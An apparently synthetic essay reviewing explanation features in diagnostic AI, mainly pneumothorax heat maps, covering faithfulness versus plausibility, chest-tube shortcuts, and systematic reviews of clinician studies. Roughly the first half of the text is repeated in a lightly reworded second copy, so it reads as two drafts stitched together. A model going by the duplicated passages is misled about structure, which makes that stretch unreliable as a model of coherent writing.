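# Explanation features in diagnostic AI: how design choices change clinicians' decisions, and how to measure the change

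## What explanation features are and what they are supposed to do

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a suggested diagnosis or a risk score, and leaves the decision to the clinician. The earliest systems, in the late 1950s, applied hand-written rules. Many current systems use machine learning, according to *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025). A machine-learning model adjusts its internal weights until its answers fit a large set of past cases, so there are no written rules for a clinician to look up. An explanation feature is any part of the display meant to show why the AI gave its advice or what evidence the advice is based on.

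A radiologist is reading a chest radiograph, and the software displays "pneumothorax, 87%" beside the image. A pneumothorax is air in the pleural space, between the lung and the chest wall, and it can kill. According to *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features*, the American College of Radiology counts it among the findings that clinicians should hear about within minutes. On an upright film it appears as a dark band along the chest wall, usually at the top or side of the lung, and a small one is easy to miss. The 87% is a true probability only if the developers have calibrated the model's raw score against real frequencies of disease. The number alone gives the radiologist no reason for the finding, but the display may add one.

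### The types of explanation feature

A heat map colours the regions of the radiograph that most influenced the output. The oldest method, the plain saliency map, takes the gradient of the model's output $f$ with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the 87% would change if that pixel changed slightly. With three colour channels $c$, the importance of pixel $p$ is $\max_c |\partial f/\partial x_{p,c}|$. Grad-CAM, a very common method, calculates importance on the network's last convolutional layer, a coarse grid of learned visual patterns. It then stretches the result to the size of the image, which is why its heat maps show soft blobs. Gradients can make a decisive pixel look irrelevant, because a small change no longer affects the output where the evidence is already overwhelming. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by summing gradients over a series of images that blend from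 a neutral reference into the patient's own, as *Clinical Domain Knowledge-Derived Template Improves Post Hoc AI Explanations in Pneumothorax Classification* (Yuan, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes.

When the input is a table of measurements, the usual explanation feature is a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each measurement pushed the prediction up or down. SHAP, the best-known method, calculates how much the prediction changes when a measurement becomes known and averages that change over every order in which the measurements could be revealed. The numbers add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. Cálem, Moreira and Jorge (2024), in *Intelligent systems in healthcare*, surveyed 42 explainable interfaces and found that feature attributions were the most common kind of explanation, mostly shown as bar charts. They put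 heat maps, which score pixels instead of measurements, in the same category.

A similar-case display shows archived radiographs that resemble the new one, along with their confirmed diagnoses. A network turns each radiograph into a list of numbers, and the system retrieves the archived films whose lists are closest to the new film's list. A counterfactual gives the smallest change to the input that would have altered the advice ("with an oxygen saturation of 97%, the risk would have fallen below the alarm threshold"). An algorithm finds it by searching through altered copies of the case. This is much harder for radiographs because a second model must generate a believable edited image, and Cálem and colleagues list counterfactuals for images among topics for future research.

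Language models have added two more explanation features, step-by-step explanations and citations. A step-by-step explanation is a written argument from findings to diagnosis, which the model generates word by word like any other text. The diagnosis may depend on this argument if the model writes the argument first, but not if it writes the diagnosis first. A citation points to a guideline or a paper. Some systems search for relevant passages and give them to the model as input before it writes its answer. In others, the model generates the reference from its trained weights alone, and the cited source may not exist.

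All of these features can be added to a model that remains opaque, in which case the literature calls them post hoc. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by construction, such as a short decision tree or a linear score in which each coefficient is the weight of its measurement, where the explanation is the calculation itself. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that if a post hoc explanation matched the model completely, the model would no longer be a black box, so every such explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. That seems too strong, since a partial explanation can be accurate about the part it covers, and an experiment can check it. Some designs fall in between. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, built a detector in which one module outlines the detached edge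 of the lung and another then produces the score. The detector generates the displayed region as part of its own processing, but how the second module arrives at the score remains unclear.

### Faithfulness, and why plausibility is no substitute

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what produced the AI's output, so checking it means comparing the explanation with the model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a strict version for heat maps, in which the map should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. A pneumonia heat map is plausible, as *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses the term, when it highlights the parts of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of pneumonia. Plausibility is therefore checked by comparing the map with the disease.

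A heat map can look right without being faithful to the model, as chest tubes show. Doctors drain a pneumothorax through a tube in the chest wall, so a tube on a radiograph is good evidence that somebody has already found one. In Rueckel and colleagues' test images, a tube appeared in 75% of those with a one-sided pneumothorax and 13% of the controls, so a model could do well by finding tubes. An intermediate version of their detector reached an AUROC (the chance that it scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing) of 0.767 for pneumothoraces with a tube and 0.601 for those without. An alert matters most for the patients without a tube. If a model relies on the tube, a heat map that highlights the top of the lung will look right but misrepresent the model. A faithful map would highlight the tube, even though that looks wrong.

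The second kind is easy to produce by accident. Yuan and colleagues took one radiologist's outline of a pneumothorax, mirrored it to cover both lungs, and widened it to make a template. They then deleted everything outside the template from each heat map. The heat maps' overlap with the true lesions rose by 97.8% on average across twelve comparisons, although the classifiers had not changed. If a classifier had relied on a tube outside the template, this procedure would have removed the only visible sign of it.

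Clinicians' approval of an explanation does not show that it reflects the model's reasoning. Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, showed three radiologists genuine heat maps mixed with artificial ones, which were drawn from the known outline of the lesion and held no information about the model's reasoning. Where the model had correctly found a pneumothorax, the radiologists called the artificial maps useful in 63% of ratings and the genuine ones in 51% or 52%. The artificial figure rests on only 30 ratings, so the gap means little, but the radiologists still called the artificial maps useful at least as often as the genuine ones.

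An implausible map is hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues cite a pneumothorax classifier with an AUROC of 99.3% whose highlighted areas covered only 7.0% of the true lesion area. The model may have used the wrong evidence, or it may have used the right evidence and the map showed it poorly. A reader can't tell which from the map alone.

Two maps of the same decision can differ, and intervening on the model can show which one more faithfully reflects what the model relied on. Wollek and colleagues used a perturbation test, in which a program replaces patches of the radiograph, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and records the model's confidence as it goes. If the map is faithful, confidence falls sharply early on. They tested Grad-CAM and a map built from the attention weights of a vision transformer (a network that relates patches of an image to one another), both explaining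 the same model. On one dataset, the area under the confidence curve was 0.04 for the attention map and 0.12 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better.

The choice of model also matters. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) ran three tests on heat maps from medical vision-language models, which take an image and answer in text. Each of these models failed at least one test, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three. Two of the tests measure how much the heat map overlaps with marked lesions, so they measure plausibility. Only the third, which covers patches of the image one at a time and checks how the output changes, directly tests faithfulness, and the vision-language models did not necessarily fail that one.

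### Three levels of effect

A design choice can change the AI's output, the clinician's action, or the result of the two together, and each of these effects needs separate evidence.

Rueckel and colleagues changed the output. The final version of their detector learned from images in which people had outlined every pneumothorax, and the difference between cases with and without a tube shrank to 0.892 against 0.831. It also learned from more hospitals, so the outlines may not account for all of the improvement. The template of Yuan and colleagues left the output unchanged and altered only the picture a clinician would see. The new picture may or may not change the clinician's action, which could be to call the surgeon, order a second film, or dismiss the alert. The joint result is what happens to patients, such as how many pneumothoraces go untreated and how many people receive a tube they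 did not need.

The same change in clinicians' behaviour can make their decisions better or worse, so measuring the behaviour is not enough to measure the result. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports a classifier that raised 1,160 flags on radiographs from outside its training hospital, 656 of them wrong. Suppose, using hypothetical rates, that readers accept 80% of flags without a heat map and 90% with one, whether the flag is right or wrong. Adding the heat map then reduces correct decisions on the flagged findings from about 534 to 519. If nine in ten of the flags had been right, the same change in acceptance would have raised correct decisions from about 858 to 951.

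### The usual promises, restated as claims

Developers and professional bodies recommend explanation features for four main reasons: trust, error detection, learning and accountability. These are hopes as they stand, but each can be restated as a claim that an experiment could refute.

In 2016 DARPA, the United States defence research agency, launched an explainable-AI programme whose declared aim was trust. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which is practical dependence on the system. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning in health, found that experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but that it swayed their decisions as much as it swayed those of novices, according to the University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes*.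 A questionnaire about trust would not have detected this influence. Explanation features should be tested on whether clinicians who see the explanation follow correct advice more often without also following wrong advice more often.

Error detection has the clearest mechanism. Wollek and colleagues suggest that a radiologist can confidently reject the advice "pneumothorax, 87%" if the heat map highlights only a chest tube. The claim is that radiologists reject more of the AI's errors with the map than without it. One reason to doubt this is that many errors don't come with such an obviously wrong map. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* examined whether a map's plausibility could separate right flags from wrong ones. It found that plausibility carried little information, because a confident false positive arises from something that resembles the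 disease and is located where the disease would be. In the one setting where plausibility was clearly informative, its relationship to errors was the reverse of that at the training hospital, so a check tuned before deployment got worse at detecting failures. That check was automated, and a radiologist, who also sees the tissue under the colour, may do better.

Explanations may help clinicians learn to diagnose or learn how the model behaves. A senior nurse in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, thought that junior staff need explanations most because they are still learning. If so, juniors who have worked with explanations should be better at diagnosing new cases on their own. The radiologists in the study by Wollek and colleagues said afterwards that the maps had helped them see the model's bias towards tubes. A researcher could test this by asking them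 to predict which new images the model will get wrong.

Of the purposes explanations are meant to serve, accountability depends most on faithfulness. When a patient is harmed, an unfaithful explanation in the record misleads the reviewer about what went wrong. To test whether explanations help reviewers, researchers could plant a known fault in a model, give reviewers the case files with or without the explanation, and count how many identify the fault.

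### Whether explanations should be required

Some authors hold that an explanation is owed whether or not it delivers the promised benefits. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus or movement towards one. The two leading figures they name are Luciano Floridi, who would add explicability to the four classical principles of medical ethics, and Alex John London, who puts accuracy first.

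The case for requiring explanations is strongest when the clinician and the AI disagree. Suppose a radiologist sees no pneumothorax on a film, but the software displays 87%. She is answerable for the decision and must be able to justify it, but she has only a number to weigh against her own reading. One author in the review calls this a "rationally irresolvable situation". *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports that clinicians thought explanations crucial above all when the AI's result differed from their own judgement. A participant in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study in HIV care, similarly said there would be little reason to open the explanation when the prediction matched the clinician's impression. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* adds that in poorer countries there may be no further test or specialist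 to settle the disagreement.

London replies that medicine has always worked this way. Doctors prescribed effective drugs long before anyone understood their mechanisms, and careful trials have often proved more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. On this view, if the radiologist knows how often an 87% from this software turns out to be right in patients like hers, she has a good reason to look again or order another film. Some of the clinicians in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* went further and described themselves as black boxes whom nobody questions.

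Defenders of an explanation requirement answer that the comparison with drugs fails because a drug's effect usually carries over from the trial to the next hospital, while a model's accuracy may not. They cite a system for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. Blackman and Veerapen accept this danger but deny that explanations solve it, since a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking reason. They say clinicians need to know which patients the developers used to train and test the model. I think the evidence supports them, at least for heat maps. In the study of classifier errors at a new hospital, heat maps mostly did not provide the warning that defenders hope for.

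## What explanation features are and what they are supposed to do

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a suggested diagnosis or a risk score, and leaves the decision to the clinician. The earliest systems, in the late 1950s, applied rules that people had written. Many current systems rely on machine learning, according to *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025). Training adjusts a model's internal weights until its answers fit a large set of past cases. Nobody wrote down the model's rules, so a clinician cannot look them up. An explanation feature is any part of the display meant to show why the AI gave its advice or what evidence the advice is based on.

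A radiologist is reading a chest radiograph, and the software displays "pneumothorax, 87%" beside the image. A pneumothorax is air in the pleural space, between the lung and the chest wall, and it can be fatal. According to *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features*, the American College of Radiology counts it among the findings that clinicians should hear about within minutes. On an upright film it appears as a dark band along the chest wall, usually at the top or side of the lung, and a small one is easy to miss. The 87% is a true probability only if the developers have calibrated the model's raw score against real frequencies of disease. The number comes without a reason, but the display may add one.

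### The types of explanation feature

A heat map colours the regions of the radiograph that most influenced the output. The plain saliency map, an early method, takes the gradient of the model's output $f$ with respect to each pixel, which measures how far the 87% would move if that pixel changed slightly. With three colour channels $c$, the importance of pixel $p$ is $\max_c |\partial f/\partial x_{p,c}|$. Grad-CAM, a very common method, calculates importance on the network's last convolutional layer, a coarse grid of learned visual patterns, and stretches the result back to the size of the image, which is why its heat maps show soft blobs. Gradients can make a decisive pixel look irrelevant, because a small change no longer moves the output where the evidence is already overwhelming. *Clinical Domain Knowledge-Derived Template Improves Post Hoc AI Explanations in Pneumothorax Classification*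 (Yuan, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes integrated gradients, a method that avoids this problem by summing gradients over a series of images that blend from a reference image into the patient's own.

When the input is a table of measurements, the usual explanation is a feature attribution, which lists how much each measurement raised or lowered the prediction. SHAP, a common method, calculates how much the prediction changes when a measurement becomes known, averaged over every order in which the measurements could become known. The resulting numbers add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average one. Cálem, Moreira and Jorge (2024), in *Intelligent systems in healthcare*, surveyed 42 explainable interfaces and found that feature contributions were the most common kind of explanation, mostly shown as bar charts. They group heat maps with these, with pixels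 in place of measurements.

A similar-case display uses a network to turn each radiograph into a list of numbers, then retrieves the archived radiographs whose lists are closest to that of the new one, along with their known diagnoses. A counterfactual gives the smallest change to the input that would have altered the advice ("with an oxygen saturation of 97%, the risk would have fallen below the alarm threshold"). An algorithm finds it by searching through altered copies of the case. This is much harder for radiographs because a second model must generate a believable edited image, and Cálem and colleagues list counterfactuals for images among the tasks for future research.

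Language models have added two more explanation features, step-by-step explanations and citations. A step-by-step explanation is a written argument from findings to diagnosis, which the model generates word by word like any other text. The argument can influence the diagnosis only if the model writes the argument first. A citation points to a guideline or a paper. Some systems search for passages first and give them to the model as input for its answer. In others, the model produces the reference from its trained weights alone, and the cited source may not exist.

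Most of these features are added to a model that remains opaque, and the literature calls them post hoc. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by construction, such as a short decision tree or a linear score in which each coefficient is the weight of its measurement, so that the calculation itself is the explanation. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if a post hoc explanation matched the model completely, the model would no longer be a black box, so every such explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. That seems too strong, since a partial explanation can be accurate about what it covers, and an experiment can check it. Some designs fall between the two types. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) built a detector with one module that outlines the detached edge of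 the lung and another that then produces the score. The detector produces the displayed region as part of its own calculation, but how the second module calculates the score remains unclear.

### Faithfulness, and why plausibility is no substitute

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what actually produced the AI's output, so checking it means comparing the explanation with the model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets a strict standard for heat maps, which should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) calls a pneumonia heat map plausible when it highlights the parts of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of pneumonia. Plausibility is therefore checked by comparing the map with the disease.

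An explanation can look right without being faithful to the model, as chest tubes show. Doctors often drain a pneumothorax through a tube in the chest wall, so a tube on a radiograph is good evidence that somebody has already found the pneumothorax. In the images on which Rueckel and colleagues tested their detectors, 75% of those with a one-sided pneumothorax showed a tube, against 13% of the controls. A model can do well on such images by finding tubes. An intermediate version of their detector reached an AUROC of 0.767 for pneumothoraces with a tube and only 0.601 for those without. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, and 0.5 is guessing. An alert matters most for the patients without a tube. If a model relies on the tube, a heat map that highlights the top of the lung misrepresents the model, even though it looks more plausible than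 a faithful map, which would highlight the tube.

Researchers can easily produce, by accident, a heat map that looks right but misrepresents what the model relied on. Yuan and colleagues made a template by taking one radiologist's outline of a pneumothorax, mirroring it to cover both lungs, and widening it. They then deleted everything outside the template from each heat map. Overlap with the true lesions rose by an average of 97.8% across twelve comparisons, although the classifiers had not changed. If a classifier had relied on a tube outside the template, the procedure would have erased the only visible sign of it.

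Clinicians' approval of an explanation also does not show that it reflects the model's reasoning. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) showed three radiologists a mix of genuine heat maps and artificial ones. The artificial maps were drawn from the known outline of the lesion and held no information about the model's reasoning. Where the model had correctly found a pneumothorax, the radiologists called the artificial maps useful in 63% of ratings and the genuine ones in 51% or 52%. The artificial figure rests on only 30 ratings, so the gap means little, but the radiologists still called the artificial maps useful at least as often as the genuine ones.

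An implausible map is also hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues cite a pneumothorax classifier with an AUROC of 99.3% whose highlighted areas covered only 7.0% of the true lesion area. The model may have used the wrong evidence, or it may have used the right evidence and the map misrepresented it. A clinician cannot tell which from the map alone.

Changing the input image can test whether an explanation map is faithful, meaning that it highlights the areas the model relied on. In the perturbation test that Wollek and colleagues ran, a program replaces patches of the radiograph, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and records the model's confidence after each change. If the map is faithful, confidence drops sharply early on. They tested two maps of the same model, one made with Grad-CAM and one built from the attention weights of a vision transformer (a network that relates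 patches of an image to one another). On one dataset, the area under the confidence curve was 0.04 for the attention map and 0.12 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. Two maps of the same decision can therefore differ, and one can be measurably more faithful than the other.

Heat map quality also depends on the model. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applied three tests to heat maps from medical vision-language models, which take in an image and answer in text. Each of these models failed at least one test, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. Two of the tests measure overlap with marked lesions, so they assess plausibility. Only the occlusion test, which covers patches of the image and checks how the output changes, directly assesses faithfulness. A vision-language model that failed at least one test may still have passed this one.

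### Three levels of effect

A design choice can change the AI's output, the clinician's action, or their combined result, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others.

Rueckel and colleagues changed their detector's output. They trained the final version on images in which people had outlined every pneumothorax, and the difference between cases with and without a tube shrank (0.892 against 0.831). The final version also learned from more hospitals, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues' template left the output unchanged and altered only the picture a clinician would see. That picture may or may not change the clinician's action, which could be to call the surgeon, order a second film, or dismiss the alert. The joint result of output and action is what happens to patients, such as how many pneumothoraces go untreated and how many people receive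 a tube they did not need.

An explanation feature can change clinicians' decisions without improving them. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports a classifier that raised 1,160 flags on radiographs from outside its training hospital, 656 of them wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that readers accept 80% of flags without a heat map and 90% with one, whether the flag is right or wrong. Correct decisions on the flagged findings then fall from about 534 to 519. If 90% of the flags had been right, the same increase in acceptance would have raised correct decisions from about 858 to 951.

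### The usual promises, restated as claims

People usually justify explanation features by the hope that they will support trust, error detection, learning and accountability. Each of these hopes can be restated as a claim that an experiment could refute.

Trust was the central aim of the explainable-AI programme that DARPA, the United States defence research agency, began in 2016. Afroogh and colleagues separate trust, which is a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which is practical dependence on the system. The University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes* describes a case where the two differed. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning in health, found that experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, yet it swayed their decisions as much as it swayed those of novices.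 A questionnaire about trust would not have measured that influence. A better test is whether clinicians who see the explanation follow correct advice more often without following wrong advice more often.

Error detection has the clearest mechanism. Wollek and colleagues suggest that if the heat map for "pneumothorax, 87%" highlights only a chest tube, the radiologist can confidently reject the advice. The claim is that she rejects more of the AI's errors with the map than without it. One reason to doubt this is that many errors do not produce such an obviously wrong map. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* examined whether a map's plausibility could separate right flags from wrong ones. It found that plausibility carried little information, because a confident false positive arises from strong apparent evidence in the chest, just as a real finding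 does. In the one setting where plausibility was clearly informative, its relationship to correctness was the reverse of that at the training hospital, so a check tuned before deployment made failure detection worse. The paper tested a statistical check, though, and a radiologist may do better because she also sees the tissue under the colour.

Explanations may teach clinicians about diagnosis or about the model. A senior nurse in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of clinicians' views, thought that junior staff need explanations most because they are still learning. If explanations help them learn, juniors who have worked with them should diagnose new cases better without the AI. The radiologists in the study by Wollek and colleagues said afterwards that the maps had helped them see a weakness in how the model handles tubes. A researcher could test this kind of learning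 by asking them to predict which new images the model will get wrong.

Of the purposes of explanation features, accountability depends most on faithfulness. If a patient is harmed, an unfaithful explanation in the record gives reviewers a false account of what went wrong. A trial could plant a known fault in a model, give reviewers the case files with or without the explanation, and count how many identify the fault.

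### Whether explanations should be required

Some authors consider the measurable benefits of explanations secondary, because they think a clinician who acts on advice should have a reason for it regardless. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor movement towards one. They name Luciano Floridi and Alex John London as the figureheads of the two sides. Floridi would add explicability to the four classical principles of medical ethics, while London puts accuracy first.

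The case for requiring explanations is strongest when the clinician and the AI disagree. If a radiologist sees no pneumothorax on a film but the software displays 87%, she must answer for the decision with only a number to weigh against her own reading. One author in the review calls this a "rationally irresolvable situation". Clinicians in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* thought explanations were especially crucial when the AI's result differed from their own judgement. A participant in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study in HIV care, saw little reason to open an explanation as long as the prediction matched the clinician's impression. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* adds that in poorer countries the data needed to confirm a diagnosis are often scarce, which makes clinicians more dependent on the AI's reasons.

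London and others reply that medicine has always worked this way. Doctors successfully treat patients with metformin and lithium without fully understanding how the drugs work, and rigorous trials have often proved more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. On this view, even without an explanation, the radiologist has a good reason to look again or order another film if she knows how often the software is right when it reports 87% for patients like hers.

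Defenders of a requirement reject the comparison with drugs because a drug's effect usually carries over from the trial to the next hospital, while a model's accuracy may not. They cite a system for diabetic eye disease that surpassed specialists during its development but could not grade many images in a Thai hospital with poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen accept the danger but deny that explanations solve it, since a sensible-looking reason can accompany a wrong answer. They say clinicians need to know whom the developers trained and tested the model on. Their argument seems stronger for heat maps, because a warning very close to the one defenders hope for was mostly absent in the study of classifier errors at a new hospital.

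The other camp goes further and argues that explanations can do harm. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that validated performance protects patients better than explanations do. Ghassemi told the University of Toronto that doctors in emergency and intensive care already over-trust software, and that an explanation attached to mistaken advice may make the mistake worse. She points to an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when a model displayed its weighting formula than when it displayed nothing. The participants were estimating apartment prices, so the result is only a warning for medicine. Babic and colleagues, whose article Health Exec summarises in *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, say that post hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", in which users feel that they understand the black box better but do not.

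Critics of the accuracy-first view point out that validation usually measures the AI alone. People do not respond to a program's output as they respond to their own judgement, so a more accurate model does not necessarily make patients healthier. This objection is sound and justifies testing clinicians and software together, with and without the explanation, but it is not evidence for explanations in particular.

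Blackman and Veerapen also argue that requiring a model to be explainable can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged, because the best explainable model cannot be more accurate than the best of all models. This is mathematically correct, but developers work with limited data and never find the best of all models. A constraint that steers a model away from relying on chest tubes can improve the one they do find. The argument also does not apply to post hoc features, which do not change the model or its accuracy.

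Some researchers give explanations a narrower role. According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues hold that accuracy is enough to justify using a model to treat today's patient, and that explanations are useful for improving future care. Ghassemi similarly wants explanations for auditing models, where a specialist with time and many cases can use them to find a fault such as the reliance on tubes.

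That would remove explanations from the radiologist's screen, and Blackman and Veerapen give an argument for doing so. Their argument is about treatment advice, but it also applies to diagnosis. A clinician who has other knowledge to compare with the AI's advice can manage without an explanation, and one who has none cannot judge the explanation. This does not account for a common situation in radiology, where a radiologist may miss a thin dark line at the top of the lung but recognise it at once when something directs her eye there. A mark on the image can do that even if it is not faithful to the model, but it can also lead her to diagnose a pneumothorax where there is only a fold of skin.

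## How little has been measured, and why

Highlighting a patch of lung can help a radiologist find a pneumothorax she had missed, or lead her to diagnose one that is not there. To measure which happens more often, researchers can give clinicians past cases with confirmed diagnoses, show the AI's advice with and without the explanation, and compare the decisions. Few studies have done this, and fewer still have included enough cases where the AI was wrong. Several systematic reviews now provide a basis for estimating roughly how many have.

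### How often anyone tests an explanation on clinicians

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) searched five databases in May 2024 for papers that evaluated explainable AI with users. Screening 8,226 papers left 274 on healthcare. On close reading, 84 of these (31%) had no user study, another 39 did not evaluate the explanation they had created, and 18 used participants without the relevant knowledge, such as people with no medical training judging predictions of breast cancer. After further exclusions, 82 studies remained.

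The 31% is probably too low for the whole field. The search terms included "user", "experiment" and "evaluation", so the search was unlikely to find a paper that presented a new heat map and never mentioned testing it on anyone.

Findings for medical imaging are similar. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, searched the literature up to November 2025 using terms for physicians, explainable AI, and surveys or questionnaires. They still excluded 90 papers at the last stage because no health professional had evaluated the explanation, which left 51.

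### What the reviews found

Of the 51 imaging studies, 37 tested attribution methods, which for images mostly means heat maps. Ud Din and colleagues recorded which outcomes each study assessed, but counted the direction of an effect only if the study used a dedicated instrument, such as a trust scale or a comparison of diagnostic accuracy. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it this way, and decision-making improved in 23 of 34. Of the other 11 decision-making studies, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

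Safety here means whether the explanation keeps clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Only 11 of the 51 studies considered it, and six tested it explicitly, for example by including cases that the AI had misclassified. Two of the six found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used displays designed to counter over-reliance. One display presented evidence for and against the diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases.

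These two sets of results barely overlap. According to the review's lists, only five of the 34 studies that measured decisions also tested safety explicitly. The figure of 23 out of 34 therefore mostly describes accuracy over a whole set of cases and cannot show what happened when the AI was wrong.

The studies are also of poor quality. The median number of clinicians was 10, and Ud Din and colleagues rated any study with fewer than 10 as having a high risk of bias. They rated 31 studies as high risk, 13 as moderate and 8 as low, which adds up to 52, so there is a small error somewhere. Their total of 861 clinicians is also generous, because it includes 118 participants from the largest study whom they elsewhere describe as non-experts.

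At least three of the eight low-risk studies measured clinicians' diagnostic decisions, and none of those three found that the explanation helped. In one, heat maps brought no significant improvement over the AI's prediction alone. In another, emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses, and in the third, accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. Three studies are too few to establish that better-conducted studies find less benefit, but they are a reason to treat the 68% figure with caution.

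Gambetti and colleagues looked beyond imaging and reviewed 31 evaluations of explainable decision support. The studies had between 3 and 116 participants, with a median of about 16, and only nine had 30 or more. Gambetti and colleagues describe typical clinician samples as below 25. They classed clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none.

Gambetti and colleagues coded no studies as negative, partly because they reserved that label for cases where clinicians saw the explanation as a clear barrier to their work. Designers can therefore learn very little from the absence of negative studies about whether explanations do harm. A study of melanoma diagnosis with 116 clinicians was coded as positive because confidence and trust rose, although the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. A neurology study was coded as neutral, although clinicians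 who found the explanations clearer tended to perform worse.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed research up to March 2023 and found only 10 eligible studies among 778 records. Trust rose in five studies, did not change in three, and rose or fell in two depending on the explanation. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias. Some of the five positive results are also weaker evidence than they appear. One comes from a survey of 295 physicians that found only an association between two opinions, perceiving AI's results as explainable and being inclined to trust it. Another comes from a study that did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

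*Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, by Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, is the most informative review of methods. It covers 42 papers from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals evaluated an explanation. Researchers reported a positive effect in 21 of the papers and a mixed effect in 14. They ran no statistical test in 29 of the 42.

| Review | Studies included | Participants per study | Direction of results |
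|---|---|---|---|
| Ud Din and colleagues | 51 on medical images, to November 2025 | Median 10 | Trust up in 24 of 33; decisions better in 23 of 34; safety better in 2 of 6 |
| Gambetti and colleagues | 31 on decision support, leading journals and conferences only | Median about 16 | Perceptions positive in 20, neutral in 11, negative in 0 |
| Babakov and colleagues | 42 on any medical task, 2018–2023 | Mostly 10 or fewer | Positive in 21, mixed in 14 |
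| Rosenbacke | 10 on trust, to March 2023 | 2 to 295 (one unreported) | Trust up in 5, unchanged in 3, varied in 2 |

Other reviews add less. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025) call *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* a meta-analysis of 62 studies, but they did not pool any effect sizes because the studies were too different. They report a lack of research on clinicians' trust and on usability in real-world settings. Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar (2025), in *Evaluating explanation performance for clinical decision support systems for non-imaging data*, likewise conclude that researchers have neglected the usability of explanations and how they fit into clinical work.

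### Overlap between the reviews, and the studies nobody published

These counts should not be added together. Ud Din and colleagues and Gambetti and colleagues both appear to include a 2024 experiment in which 16 doctors looked for spinal fractures using differently coloured heat maps. Gambetti and colleagues list it as positive. Ud Din and colleagues list its effect on trust as "mixed", because trust depended on how fine-grained the map was. The two reviews coded slightly different things, so both could be right, but whether a result counts as "positive" evidently depends on who codes it.

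Elsewhere the reviews overlap surprisingly little. Judging by author and year, the Gambetti and Rosenbacke reviews have no studies in common, although both searches were for evaluations by clinicians and the periods they covered overlap by more than five years. Each review covers only part of a scattered literature, so a new search with different terms might well find a different mix of results.

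Reviewers excluded some strong experiments under their own rules. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues left out 19 papers in which the researchers had simulated the AI, reasoning that real explanation methods have limitations that simulated ones lack. That is fair, but simulation lets an experimenter decide exactly when the advice is wrong, which a study of over-reliance needs. Ud Din and colleagues left out an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions because people had designed the explanations by hand. Heat maps did not reduce over-reliance in that experiment, so excluding it made the evidence on safety look slightly better than it is.

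Publication bias could inflate the positive share further. Researchers who find that their explanation made no difference may not write the study up, and journals may reject it if they do. Suppose every positive study of decision-making is published but only half of the others are. The 11 studies without a positive result in the imaging review would then represent 22 that were conducted, and the true share of positive results would be 23 of 45, or 51%, instead of 68%.

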